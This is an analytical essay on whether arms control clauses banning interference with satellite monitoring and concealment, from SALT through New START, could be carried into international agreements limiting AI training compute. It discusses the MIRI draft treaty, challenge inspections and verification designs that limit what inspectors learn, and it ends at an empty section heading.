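# Non-interference and anti-concealment clauses in international AI agreements

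## The Cold War clauses and what an AI agreement would have to monitor

Non-interference and anti-concealment clauses are promises in some arms control treaties. Under a non-interference clause, a state agrees not to disrupt the satellites, radars and listening stations that another party uses to check whether it is complying with the treaty. Under an anti-concealment clause, it agrees not to hide from those systems the weapons or facilities that the treaty limits. The United States and the Soviet Union made both promises in the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the United States and Russia were still including them in treaties in 2010.

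The question is whether an agreement limiting AI development should include the same promises. Any such limit needs a way to catch a state that breaks it, and most of the evidence would be on that state's own territory, in buildings full of specialized chips. Other governments could ask to inspect the buildings, or they could watch from outside, as the superpowers did. If they watch from outside, it matters a good deal whether the state is allowed to jam their sensors or cover what they are observing.

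### Watching from outside

For decades Soviet governments refused to admit foreign inspectors to military sites, arguing that inspection was a cover for espionage, and American governments would not accept limits they could not check. By the late 1960s each side could photograph the other's missile fields from reconnaissance satellites without permission, which gave them a way to check limits without inspectors. The treaties called such systems "national technical means of verification" (NTM). The term covers a state's own remote monitoring equipment, chiefly satellites but also radars and stations that pick up radio signals. Its blandness was useful because neither government had officially acknowledged its photographic satellites, and American officials expected Moscow to dislike any public mention of them.

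Negotiators had to rely on satellites to check compliance, so they limited things that satellites could count. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 (reprinted with the *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR* on missile defenses, 1972) froze construction of fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles but did not limit the number of missiles. Missiles can be stored in a shed, whereas silos take months to dig and show up well in photographs.

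SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, limited missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These limits were harder to verify because satellites cannot count the warheads under a nose cone. The treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) therefore includes a counting rule. Once a party has tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counts as a multiple-warhead launcher, whatever it holds. The treaty took a similar approach to aircraft. The Soviet Union had thirty-one Myasishchev tankers that looked like heavy bombers, and it agreed to give them, within six months of the treaty's entry into force, observable features showing that they could not do a bomber's job.

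On-site inspections eventually supplemented satellite monitoring. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the United States and Russia still relied on their own technical means for most of the information they needed, and used data exchanges and site visits to confirm it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

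### The SALT formula

A state that depends on its satellites is exposed in two ways. The other side can attack the satellite, or it can leave the satellite alone and cover the silo. The negotiators of 1972 dealt with both in Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which capped defenses against missile attack. The article has three short paragraphs in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's text of the treaty (1972):

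1. Each party shall use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law."
2. Neither party may interfere with the other's national technical means when they operate in accordance with paragraph 1.
3. Neither party may use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification by national technical means." A further sentence exempts current construction and overhaul practices.

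The Interim Agreement, signed the same day as the ABM Treaty, repeats the three paragraphs in its Article V (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021), and Article XV of SALT II repeats them almost word for word. The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with setting the precedent, because in it the superpowers accepted each other's remote monitoring and banned interference with it.

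The non-interference paragraph concerns acts against another party's equipment. None of the 1972 and 1979 texts lists such acts, but FAS's *Article IV*, an American analysis of a later treaty with a similar clause, states that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" the other side's systems. Paragraph 2 protects only systems that operate lawfully under paragraph 1. Satellites qualify because states do not treat orbit as anyone's airspace, but a spy plane over Siberia would not. The texts do not define national technical means, so the reach of the clause depends on what international law permits at the time, which is open to argument for newer methods of collection. The clause also does not restrict hardware, so a party could build a ground-based weapon able to destroy satellites without violating Article XII, as long as it did not use the weapon on a protected one.

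The concealment paragraph concerns what a state does at home. A measure breaches it only if it is deliberate, impedes checking by technical means, and hides something that bears on compliance with that particular treaty. A party to the ABM Treaty could therefore camouflage every tank factory in the country. In SALT II, the two sides defined "deliberate" measures as those carried out deliberately to hinder or impede verification. They applied the ban to missile testing as well as deployment, with specific understandings on shelters over silos and on the encryption of telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits to its engineers in flight. The parties could take innocent breaches to the Standing Consultative Commission, a private US-Soviet body.

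### What later treaties changed

The 1987 INF Treaty dropped the word "deliberate" from the ban on concealment. Article XII, in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, bans concealment measures that impede verification, so a party no longer had to show what the other side intended. The treaty also replaced the general exemption for existing practices with a narrower one for normal training, maintenance and operations inside deployment areas.

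The same article also creates a duty to reveal, which the SALT texts lack. For a transitional period of at most three years, either party could ask the other, six times a year, to open the roofs of launcher shelters at a base for road-mobile intercontinental missiles and display the missiles. The other party had six hours to comply. According to the text that Equipo Nizkor publishes, START I, the 1991 strategic arms treaty, extended this duty to rail-mobile missiles and bombers, allowed seven requests a year, and required displays to begin within twelve hours.

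START I also made satellites more useful for monitoring by restricting where launchers could be. Road-mobile launchers had to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometers and could leave only for specified purposes. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, likewise confined deployed launchers to missile bases, as "The World and Japan" Database's text of New START (2010) shows. Under such rules, a launcher seen outside the permitted locations is evidence of a violation, even if the analyst doesn't know how many launchers the other side has in total. This approach applies to computing facilities better than most Cold War precedents do.

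The table sets out the clauses in three bilateral treaties and two multilateral ones.

| Treaty and article | Parties | What the clause protects | Concealment it bans | Status today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987), Art. XII | United States, Soviet Union | Each party's NTM, if used lawfully | Measures that impede checking by NTM; exempts normal training, maintenance and operations in deployment areas, including weather shelters | Ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew |
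| START I (1991), Art. IX | United States, Soviet Union; later Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine in its place | Each party's NTM, if used lawfully | Measures that impede checking by NTM, expressly including test ranges; exempts cover at missile bases and deployment areas, and weather shelters | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START (2010), Art. X | United States, Russia | Each party's NTM, if used lawfully | As in START I, but the exemption no longer mentions deployment areas | Expired on 5 February 2026; renewal failed |
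| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990), Art. XV | NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states | "National or multinational" technical means, if used lawfully | Measures that impede checking by those means; exempts normal training, maintenance and operations | Russia withdrew in November 2023; NATO parties then suspended the treaty |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT, 1996), Art. IV | Open to all states | The treaty's own monitoring network, and NTM used lawfully and with respect for sovereignty | No ban among the general provisions; states may shield sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty | Not in force |

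None of the five is in force between the United States and Russia. The United States left the ABM Treaty, where the formula began, in June 2002, according to the reference page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. New START could run for ten years plus an extension of up to five, and it lasted the full fifteen. The encyclopedia entry *New START* dates its expiry to 5 February 2026, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) refers to its "failed renewal." The CTBT has never taken effect because every state on a named list must ratify it first, as CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2023) explains. Anyone who proposes these clauses for AI is therefore borrowing tested wording from agreements that have ended or never took effect.

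### Are the clauses a bilateral device?

Non-interference and anti-concealment clauses seem to appear only in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, counted the clauses in the centre's database, which holds 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They found ten non-interference clauses and seven concealment bans, all in bilateral treaties. They infer that a multilateral AI treaty that protected national technical means would be novel.

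The last two rows of the table contradict this. Article XV of the CFE Treaty, as given in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, explicitly contains both clauses. It also broadens the non-interference clause to protect "multinational" as well as national technical means. Article IV of the CTBT also contains a non-interference clause.

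The database's stated scope does not explain the gap. Both treaties fall inside the 1959–2015 window, and the database includes multilateral agreements. Wan and colleagues, who drew on 31 agreements from it, score the Biological Weapons Convention, the Antarctic Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, all of which are multilateral. The CTBT is very probably in the database too, because the centre keeps a copy of the *CTBT* under its data site's banner, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite the treaty's 337-facility monitoring network when they discuss the data. The CFE Treaty may be missing. For the CTBT, a coding decision is the likelier explanation, perhaps because its non-interference clause shares a paragraph with protection for the treaty's own network. Whatever the cause, the claim of novelty is wrong, because states put both promises into a multilateral treaty in 1990.

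The broader pattern still holds, though. Six US-Soviet or US-Russian agreements contain both clauses (the ABM Treaty, the Interim Agreement, SALT II, INF, START I and New START), which is close to the Uppsala figure of seven concealment bans. The CFE Treaty is multilateral, but it divides its members into two groups and sets ceilings for each, so it keeps much of the two-sided structure of the Cold War.

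The CTBT is a better test of what happens when the whole world negotiates, and its clauses came out weaker. Some states opposed any role for national technical means, arguing that the few countries with good satellites and sensors would use them selectively. The United States insisted on a role for them, and the final text lets a party request an on-site inspection based on information from its own technical means. According to FAS, the concessions made in return included an added phrase about "respect for the sovereignty of States," which the United States regarded as changing nothing, and an express right to protect sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty. The general provisions contain no concealment ban like SALT's.

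Wan and colleagues reach a compatible result by scoring agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties score highest: START I at 58.69, New START at 56.84 and INF at 53.74, against 18.82 for the Biological Weapons Convention. They attribute the difference to political symmetry, meaning that both superpowers had the capability and the incentive to demand rigorous checks of each other. Provisions on national technical means are one of the score's six components, and the researchers chose the weights themselves, so the ranking partly reflects how they designed the score. Still, it suggests that an AI agreement between the United States and China could borrow fairly directly from the SALT line of treaties, while a global agreement would probably start from something like the CTBT's compromise.

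### What there would be to watch

An AI model is the product of a training run, a computation in which thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. A run often takes weeks or months. The weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and anyone who copies them has the model. The chips sit in data centers, buildings with heavy power supplies and large cooling systems.

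Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, each of which is one FLOP. An agreement could therefore set a threshold in FLOP and forbid runs above it, or require permission for them. The total is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time

Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a site has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and achieving 40 percent of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the threshold in about 29 days. A site with 1,000 of the same chips needs about 290 days. Foreign analysts with good satellite imagery might estimate the number of chips from the size of the building, its cooling and its power lines, but they can't see what the chips are computing or how long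 they have worked on the same job.

A state could break such an agreement in two different ways, and the Cold War clauses are more relevant to one than to the other. The first is to build a facility that holds enough chips to fall under the rules and never report it to the other parties. This resembles the launcher outside its permitted base. If the agreement requires states to declare every large cluster of chips, then finding an undeclared one is most of the proof of a violation, and a ban on concealment would clearly help. START I also provides a precedent for following up, since it gave the parties a right to visit suspect sites to confirm that no covert missile assembly was taking place.

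The other violation is a prohibited run at a known site. The other parties know where the building is and roughly what it contains, but not how the owner is using it. The SALT II negotiators faced the same problem with warheads hidden under a nose cone, and solved it by assuming the worst about every launcher of a tested type. An AI agreement could likewise treat every cluster above a certain size as if it were running the forbidden computation. But a missile silo serves only the military, while a large data center serves businesses, hospitals and laboratories on the same chips, so a cap on clusters would forbid a great deal of harmless work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw a similar contrast with chemical weapons, noting that sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Without a cap, parties would need information from inside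 the building, and satellites are a poor source of it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new multilateral inspectorate that would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary reporting, and carry out inspections when something looks wrong. They also expect states to keep some monitoring of computing under national control, as they did with satellite monitoring. Inspection procedures for chemical weapons written in 1997 largely still work, but AI capabilities move on cycles of six to 24 months. They warn that any definition in a treaty, such as a FLOP threshold or a minimum cluster size, could therefore be out of date before the parties finished ratifying it.

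No international agreement yet caps training runs or clusters. Andersson Sundén and colleagues consider what inspection such an agreement would need, but not whether relations between the United States and China would permit one. The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it is a forum for talks and sets no ceiling on chips or training runs. The SALT formula bans only concealment that impedes checking compliance with a treaty's own provisions, so a clause modeled on it would not prohibit a state from hiding a data center until governments agree on a limit.

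## The case for putting the SALT clauses into an AI agreement

Governments that agreed on a ceiling for training runs and promised to declare every large cluster of AI chips would still spy on each other's data centers, whether or not the treaty mentioned it. The case for the SALT clauses starts from this. The fullest draft that contains the clauses is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They propose an international halt to the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect every party to keep looking for secret projects out of concern for its own security, and they would rather protect that effort than try to replace it.

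### What the clauses would add

Without a non-interference clause, a government that dislikes foreign satellites over its data centers can jam them without breaking any arms control promise. The other side then has to guess whether it is dealing with ordinary counterintelligence or with cheating. A clause mainly adds predictability, because it settles in advance which responses are off limits. It does not make more monitoring lawful, since the SALT wording, which Scher and colleagues keep, protects only collection that international law already permits.

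A stronger argument concerns undeclared sites. Inspectors usually start from a list that the inspected state supplies, and that list may be incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreements, inspectors concentrated on declared facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret ones without the inspectors noticing, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). The agency did eventually investigate undeclared facilities in four countries that Baker examined, but its routine procedures were not the main prompt in any of them. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, the main or only prompt was tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the agency was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the 1991 Gulf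 War.

Four countries is a small sample, and almost all the evidence comes from states that had not accepted the agency's stronger inspection rules. The Syrian tip also arrived after Israel had bombed the reactor. But the pattern fits the problem that worries Scher and colleagues, who predict that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors who visited only declared data centers could not settle that suspicion.

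A ban can also turn concealment into a warning. Governments cover buildings for many innocent reasons, so in the absence of a ban a covered building means little. Some invented numbers show the effect. Say that Washington puts the chance of a secret Chinese project at 5 percent. A state with such a project covers its building 90 percent of the time, and an honest state that fears spies does so 60 percent of the time. If American analysts see a covered building, the chance of a secret project rises only to about 7 percent:

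(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.07

Now add a ban that honest states mostly obey, so that they cover their buildings only 10 percent of the time. The same sighting raises the chance to about 32 percent:

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

The improvement comes entirely from the clause requiring honest states to give up cover they would have liked to keep. The warning also works only if somebody notices the cover. Operators usually notice when a satellite is jammed, but a data center could be disguised as a warehouse well enough that nobody notices. The non-interference clause should therefore give a more dependable warning than the concealment ban.

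Past arms control agreements give some reason to think that states would agree to such terms. The 1972 agreements relied on national technical means alone, and inspections came fifteen years later. Baker infers from such cases that states are relatively open to monitoring from a distance. He cites Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, who recalled non-interference as "one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement."

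The inference is weaker than it looks, because in 1972 neither superpower could keep the other's satellites away without attacking them, and by 2010 both had lived with the clause for almost forty years. Easy acceptance also does not mean that the monitoring is good enough. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2002, had no verification provisions of its own. According to Baker, American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance with it once START I and its inspections had ended.

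### Article X of the MIRI draft

Article X leaves much of the search for violations to the parties. They monitor one another with their own intelligence services, and a central technical body pools what they choose to share. The article then copies all three parts of the SALT formula almost word for word from the ABM Treaty. The draft departs from the 1972 treaty by naming cyber capabilities alongside satellites in its definition of national technical means and by dropping the exemption for existing practices.

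Article V separately bans parties from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips to keep a cluster off the register. This goes further than the SALT wording because it applies even to acts that satellites could not have detected.

Article X, which covers states outside the agreement, has no equivalent in the SALT texts. It encourages but does not oblige parties to help detect dangerous AI work in those states and to support each other's monitoring of them. Scher and colleagues reason that every party already has a strong motive to monitor these states, and that it would be unprecedented for the central body to build an intelligence service capable of reassuring everyone. A state that never joined has made no commitments under the agreement, so it remains free to jam and conceal.

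Scher and colleagues concede that national technical means "would not be sufficient for detecting all dangerous violations." A military base may keep foreign intelligence out completely, and satellites could not detect a few researchers working on a new approach to AI with ordinary hardware. The rest of Article X is meant to fill these gaps.

One remedy is to protect whistleblowers. The draft covers employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations, along with relatives who help them or are at risk. Contract terms that would silence them are void, retaliation is a violation, and other parties must offer asylum. Scher and colleagues added these terms because nothing in the nuclear safeguards system protects informants from their own governments. They also expect some people inside a secret project to be frightened of what they are building. But a government that is secretly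 breaking the agreement is unlikely to respect its rules on retaliation, so most of the value probably comes from the offer of asylum.

The other remedy is the challenge inspection, which Scher and colleagues model on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party with credible information about a suspected site can request one. If the Executive Council approves, the host state must grant access within 24 hours. During that time, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This would make it hard to remove racks of chips by truck, but it would not stop anyone from sending model weights over a network. Both the host and the requesting party must approve the inspectors, who may report only information relevant to the agreement.

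No party has to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit. That number has precedent in the INF Treaty, START I and New START, for which Baker gives annual quotas of 10 to 28. But those quotas covered visits to declared facilities, whereas a hidden data center could be in any large building with a good power supply. Twenty visits would be of little use to a party that had to pick buildings at random. Satellites and other sources would narrow the list, which is a good argument for the SALT clauses. An inspection could then confirm or dispel the suspicion in a way that outsiders would believe.

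### Who can order an inspection

*Article X*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same text. The SALT paragraphs, the 24 hours and the limit of twenty are identical. The voting rules differ, which changes how much the monitoring clauses must accomplish.

In the book's version, an international agency carries out inspections once a majority of its Executive Council approves them. The full text on the site, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives the council fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have seats, and the other ten are elected by region. Eight votes could so send inspectors into China or the United States, and neither country would have a veto. The CTBT would require a larger majority, which Baker reports as 30 votes out of 51.

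The MIRI draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, and requires consensus. A state under suspicion keeps its vote, so either country could block any inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that no agreement is viable without both countries and that fewer members can decide faster, but this arrangement makes the inspection right weakest against the two states most able to cheat.

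The MIRI draft makes up for some of this with a paragraph that the book's version lacks. Under it, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort based on their existing intelligence services, and the technical body must give both of them everything it receives, unfiltered. The agency in the book's version would instead keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Scher and colleagues seem right to think that neither government would trust a verdict that did not rest on its own analysis. Because each country does its own verification, the non-interference clause matters more in the MIRI draft than in the book's version. If China vetoes an inspection, for example, the United States has to rely in large part on its satellites.

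Requiring consensus also weakens the early warning. A party accused of jamming a satellite would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. After that, the council would have to make any formal finding of violation, and an accused superpower would have a vote. The draft lets a single party act against a state that is developing superintelligence, by sabotage or even military force, but only for breaches of the substantive rules on training, chips and research, which do not include Article X. Interference would be grounds for alarm and for a complaint, much as it was under SALT, and the other side would have to decide for itself what the interference meant.

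Both sets of drafters are modest about the legal work. The book's site warns that its drafters "are not policymakers" and are not well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues write that precedent shows that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it will be effective. This raises the question of what made the mechanism effective originally.

### Countable, visible and roughly equal

The SALT bargain depended on two favorable facts. Satellites could count the launchers it limited, and the two sides were roughly equal, so both had missiles to be monitored and satellites to be protected from interference.

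Chips are much harder to count than missile silos because they can be shipped in boxes, and a satellite cannot tell a full server hall from a half-empty one. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought into China between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity. That tenfold range makes it hard to establish a national total. The draft partly avoids this problem by requiring every cluster above a certain size to be in a declared facility, so any such cluster found elsewhere is a violation whatever the total. The draft relies on sales records, registers and inspectors for the count itself.

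How easily foreign governments can detect a cluster depends on its size. The table shows which methods Scher and colleagues think would help those governments verify that a state has declared its clusters, and how long each cluster would take to reach the draft's ceiling for a training run. The times assume low-precision arithmetic at half of the chips' top speed.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the ceiling | Satellites and aircraft | Monitoring of electricity use | Human intelligence and interviews | Whistleblowers |
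|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Not useful | Not useful | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

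These ratings are informed guesses, and nobody has tested them against a state that was trying to hide. The physical reasoning behind the top rows is sound, though. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling. A site like that has a substation and gives off heat that shows up in thermal images. A builder could bury the power lines, but the digging would be visible. A better disguise is a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure none has been converted into a data center. In a country with more than twenty smelters, those visits alone could use up the year's challenge inspections.

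As the row for 1,000 chips shows, satellites are unreliable at detecting a cluster of that size, yet it could finish a prohibited run in 12 days. A ban on concealment from satellites does little when satellites would not have picked out the building anyway. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. Partly for this reason, they want to ban research into better algorithms and more efficient chips. The usefulness of monitoring in their plan therefore depends on a second prohibition that is harder to verify than the first.

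Another difference is that a silo took months to dig, so the other side could watch and complain while the work went on. Even a 12-day training run leaves little time for a complaint, a reply and an inspection. Any useful warning would have to come earlier, while the state was gathering chips and fitting out the building. The clauses are most valuable in that period, which is an argument for having them in force before anyone has built a large secret site. Scher and colleagues think that probably none exists yet.

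Equality is closer to being met than the other two conditions, at least between the United States and China. Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Each country would have much to monitor in the other, and each could respond to interference by interfering in return. The two countries are less equal in hardware. Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, so the United States probably has better access than China to the sales records that would expose a hidden stockpile. That advantage will shrink as China makes more of its own chips.

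The clauses offer less to countries other than the United States and China. The MIRI draft is intended for worldwide membership, and every party would give up the right to hide from foreign sensors, but only those two countries would be guaranteed the unfiltered results. A country with no satellites of its own gains little from a promise not to jam them, so it would need another reason to sign, such as the access to AI chips that the draft reserves for members.

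## The case for relying on agreed monitoring that limits what is revealed

Satellites cannot show what a data center's chips are computing, so that evidence has to come from inside the building, and the state that controls the building has to allow its release. Some researchers therefore want to do most of the checking through agreed monitoring. They would design the sensors, records and inspections to show whether the state is complying and as little else as possible, and would use satellites and spies to check what this monitoring misses.

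### Why states turn inspectors away

Inspectors who come to check one thing also see others. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this extra exposure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement.

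In their model, one state is tempted to arm in secret while another watches it. With the discounting of future gains left out, the first state has no reason to cheat if

(p + q(1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret program succeeds within a given period, and q is the chance that the watching state detects a program that has not yet succeeded. R is the most the watching state can offer in return for compliance, which the cheater loses once the watching state finds out. G is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than if it is caught without them, and c is the cost of the attempt.

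The faster a secret program is likely to succeed, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 4, G is 10 and c is 0.5. If the program has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in each period, a 22 percent chance of detection is enough. If the chance of success doubles to 40 percent, the chance of detection has to rise to 79 percent. The chance of detection, q, also has a ceiling, because detecting more usually takes more access, and access exposes secrets. If deterrence requires a q above that ceiling, the two sides can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one. AI looks like a demanding case, since a secret training run could succeed within days or weeks.

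Iraq shows what happens when a state cannot safely reveal enough to prove its compliance. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office responsible for concealing the programs also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials thought the obstruction meant Iraq was still hiding something, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the 2003 war. The case is also a warning about anti-concealment clauses, because a state that has given up its weapons may still have strong reasons to keep foreigners out.

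The INF Treaty is an example of agreed monitoring that limited what inspectors could learn. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, so satellites could not keep track of them. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere," then realized they could not accept Soviet inspections of their own plants on those terms. They later settled on intrusive inspection of a single missile factory, and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. The sensor is the closest Cold War precedent for the AI monitoring tools researchers now want to build, which would check compliance while keeping other information secret.

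### Where AI compute falls

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two variables to explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military form from its civilian one, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across. They assessed 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time.

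| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Military form easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | Warships, aircraft, armored vehicles. States relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Military form hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

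Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone." The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly from the late 1970s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. American officials insisted the shuttle was harmless, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections would expose too much about American military and commercial satellites.

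The two studies differ on why SALT I succeeded after a proposed missile freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped but give more weight to a change in the missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were not. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors alone may do little for an agreement if what it limits looks the same whether or not a state is cheating.

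Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. But they were considering military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden deep in their code, and they excluded components such as microprocessors from their data. AI compute is more distinguishable than they rate AI in general, at least when a cluster is large enough for satellites to identify. If a ceiling applied to every large training run, inspectors would also need to know only the size of each run, not whether it was military or civilian. Determining that size would still require evidence from inside the data center.

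AI compute scores badly on integration. Because civilian and military work can share the same chips, an inspector who measures how heavily the chips are used may also learn how quickly the country could put them to military use. Nuclear inspectors pose less of a threat because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a state's tanks or ships. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping large clusters away from military equipment, which would improve AI's score. Inspectors would then see less, but they could still infer just as much from records of chip use.

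### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks that these difficulties make one another worse. His *Proving the Negative* (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. The agreement would give warning of the runs without limiting them. Daley considers even this plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, since a country that expected this would gain by hiding its progress.

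Suppose that American negotiators ask China for daily records of chip use at its large data centers. Chinese officials worry about what American analysts could infer from them, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, so they offer monthly totals instead. But a prohibited 12-day run could go unnoticed in the total for an otherwise ordinary month. American opponents of the agreement use this gap to demand a higher standard of proof. Negotiators can only meet that standard with more intrusive monitoring, which makes the Chinese officials more worried about espionage than they were at the start.

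Daley expects AI to speed this up. Better analysis can find violations in less data, but it can also extract more secrets from the same data. A state has to consider what foreign analysts may be able to learn in five years from records they store today. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

The demand for a higher standard is a political step. Daley draws here on *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), which covers decades of argument over a test ban. Daley takes from it the point that instruments can show how likely a violation is to escape notice, but not how much risk is acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven, and neither number was based on seismology. Opponents of a ban also pointed out,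 correctly, that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. But how easy this was depended on assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could always choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest.

American officials tried to define an adequate standard. In the 1980s the negotiator Paul Nitze said that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side the benefit. During the START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk, as New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* recounts. The official standard became stricter from one treaty to the next, but the United States still signed START.

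Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role. They argue that hawks can block agreements only because each side, to protect its secrets, refuses the monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. If so, a channel that protected secrets well would solve most of the political problem too. The test ban dispute makes this seem optimistic, since people who don't want an agreement can usually find another way the other side might cheat. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role, arguing in a 2026 book that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

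Daley's main remedy is what he calls "filterability." The monitoring system itself would have to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, because an inspector's promise to ignore collateral intelligence, meaning secrets that have no bearing on compliance, would not be enough. The inspected state could check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much information leaked when someone asked the same question many times or combined the answers with other data.

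Daley also wants the parties to test possible methods of cheating together, using scenarios agreed in advance, and to publish the conclusions and the range of uncertainty while keeping the methods secret. This responds to a Cold War complaint, described in *Politics of verification*, that supporters and opponents of arms control both exaggerated while secrecy left the public with few facts for judging between them. Daley claims only that these measures would slow the loop. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

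### The Oxford and RAND designs

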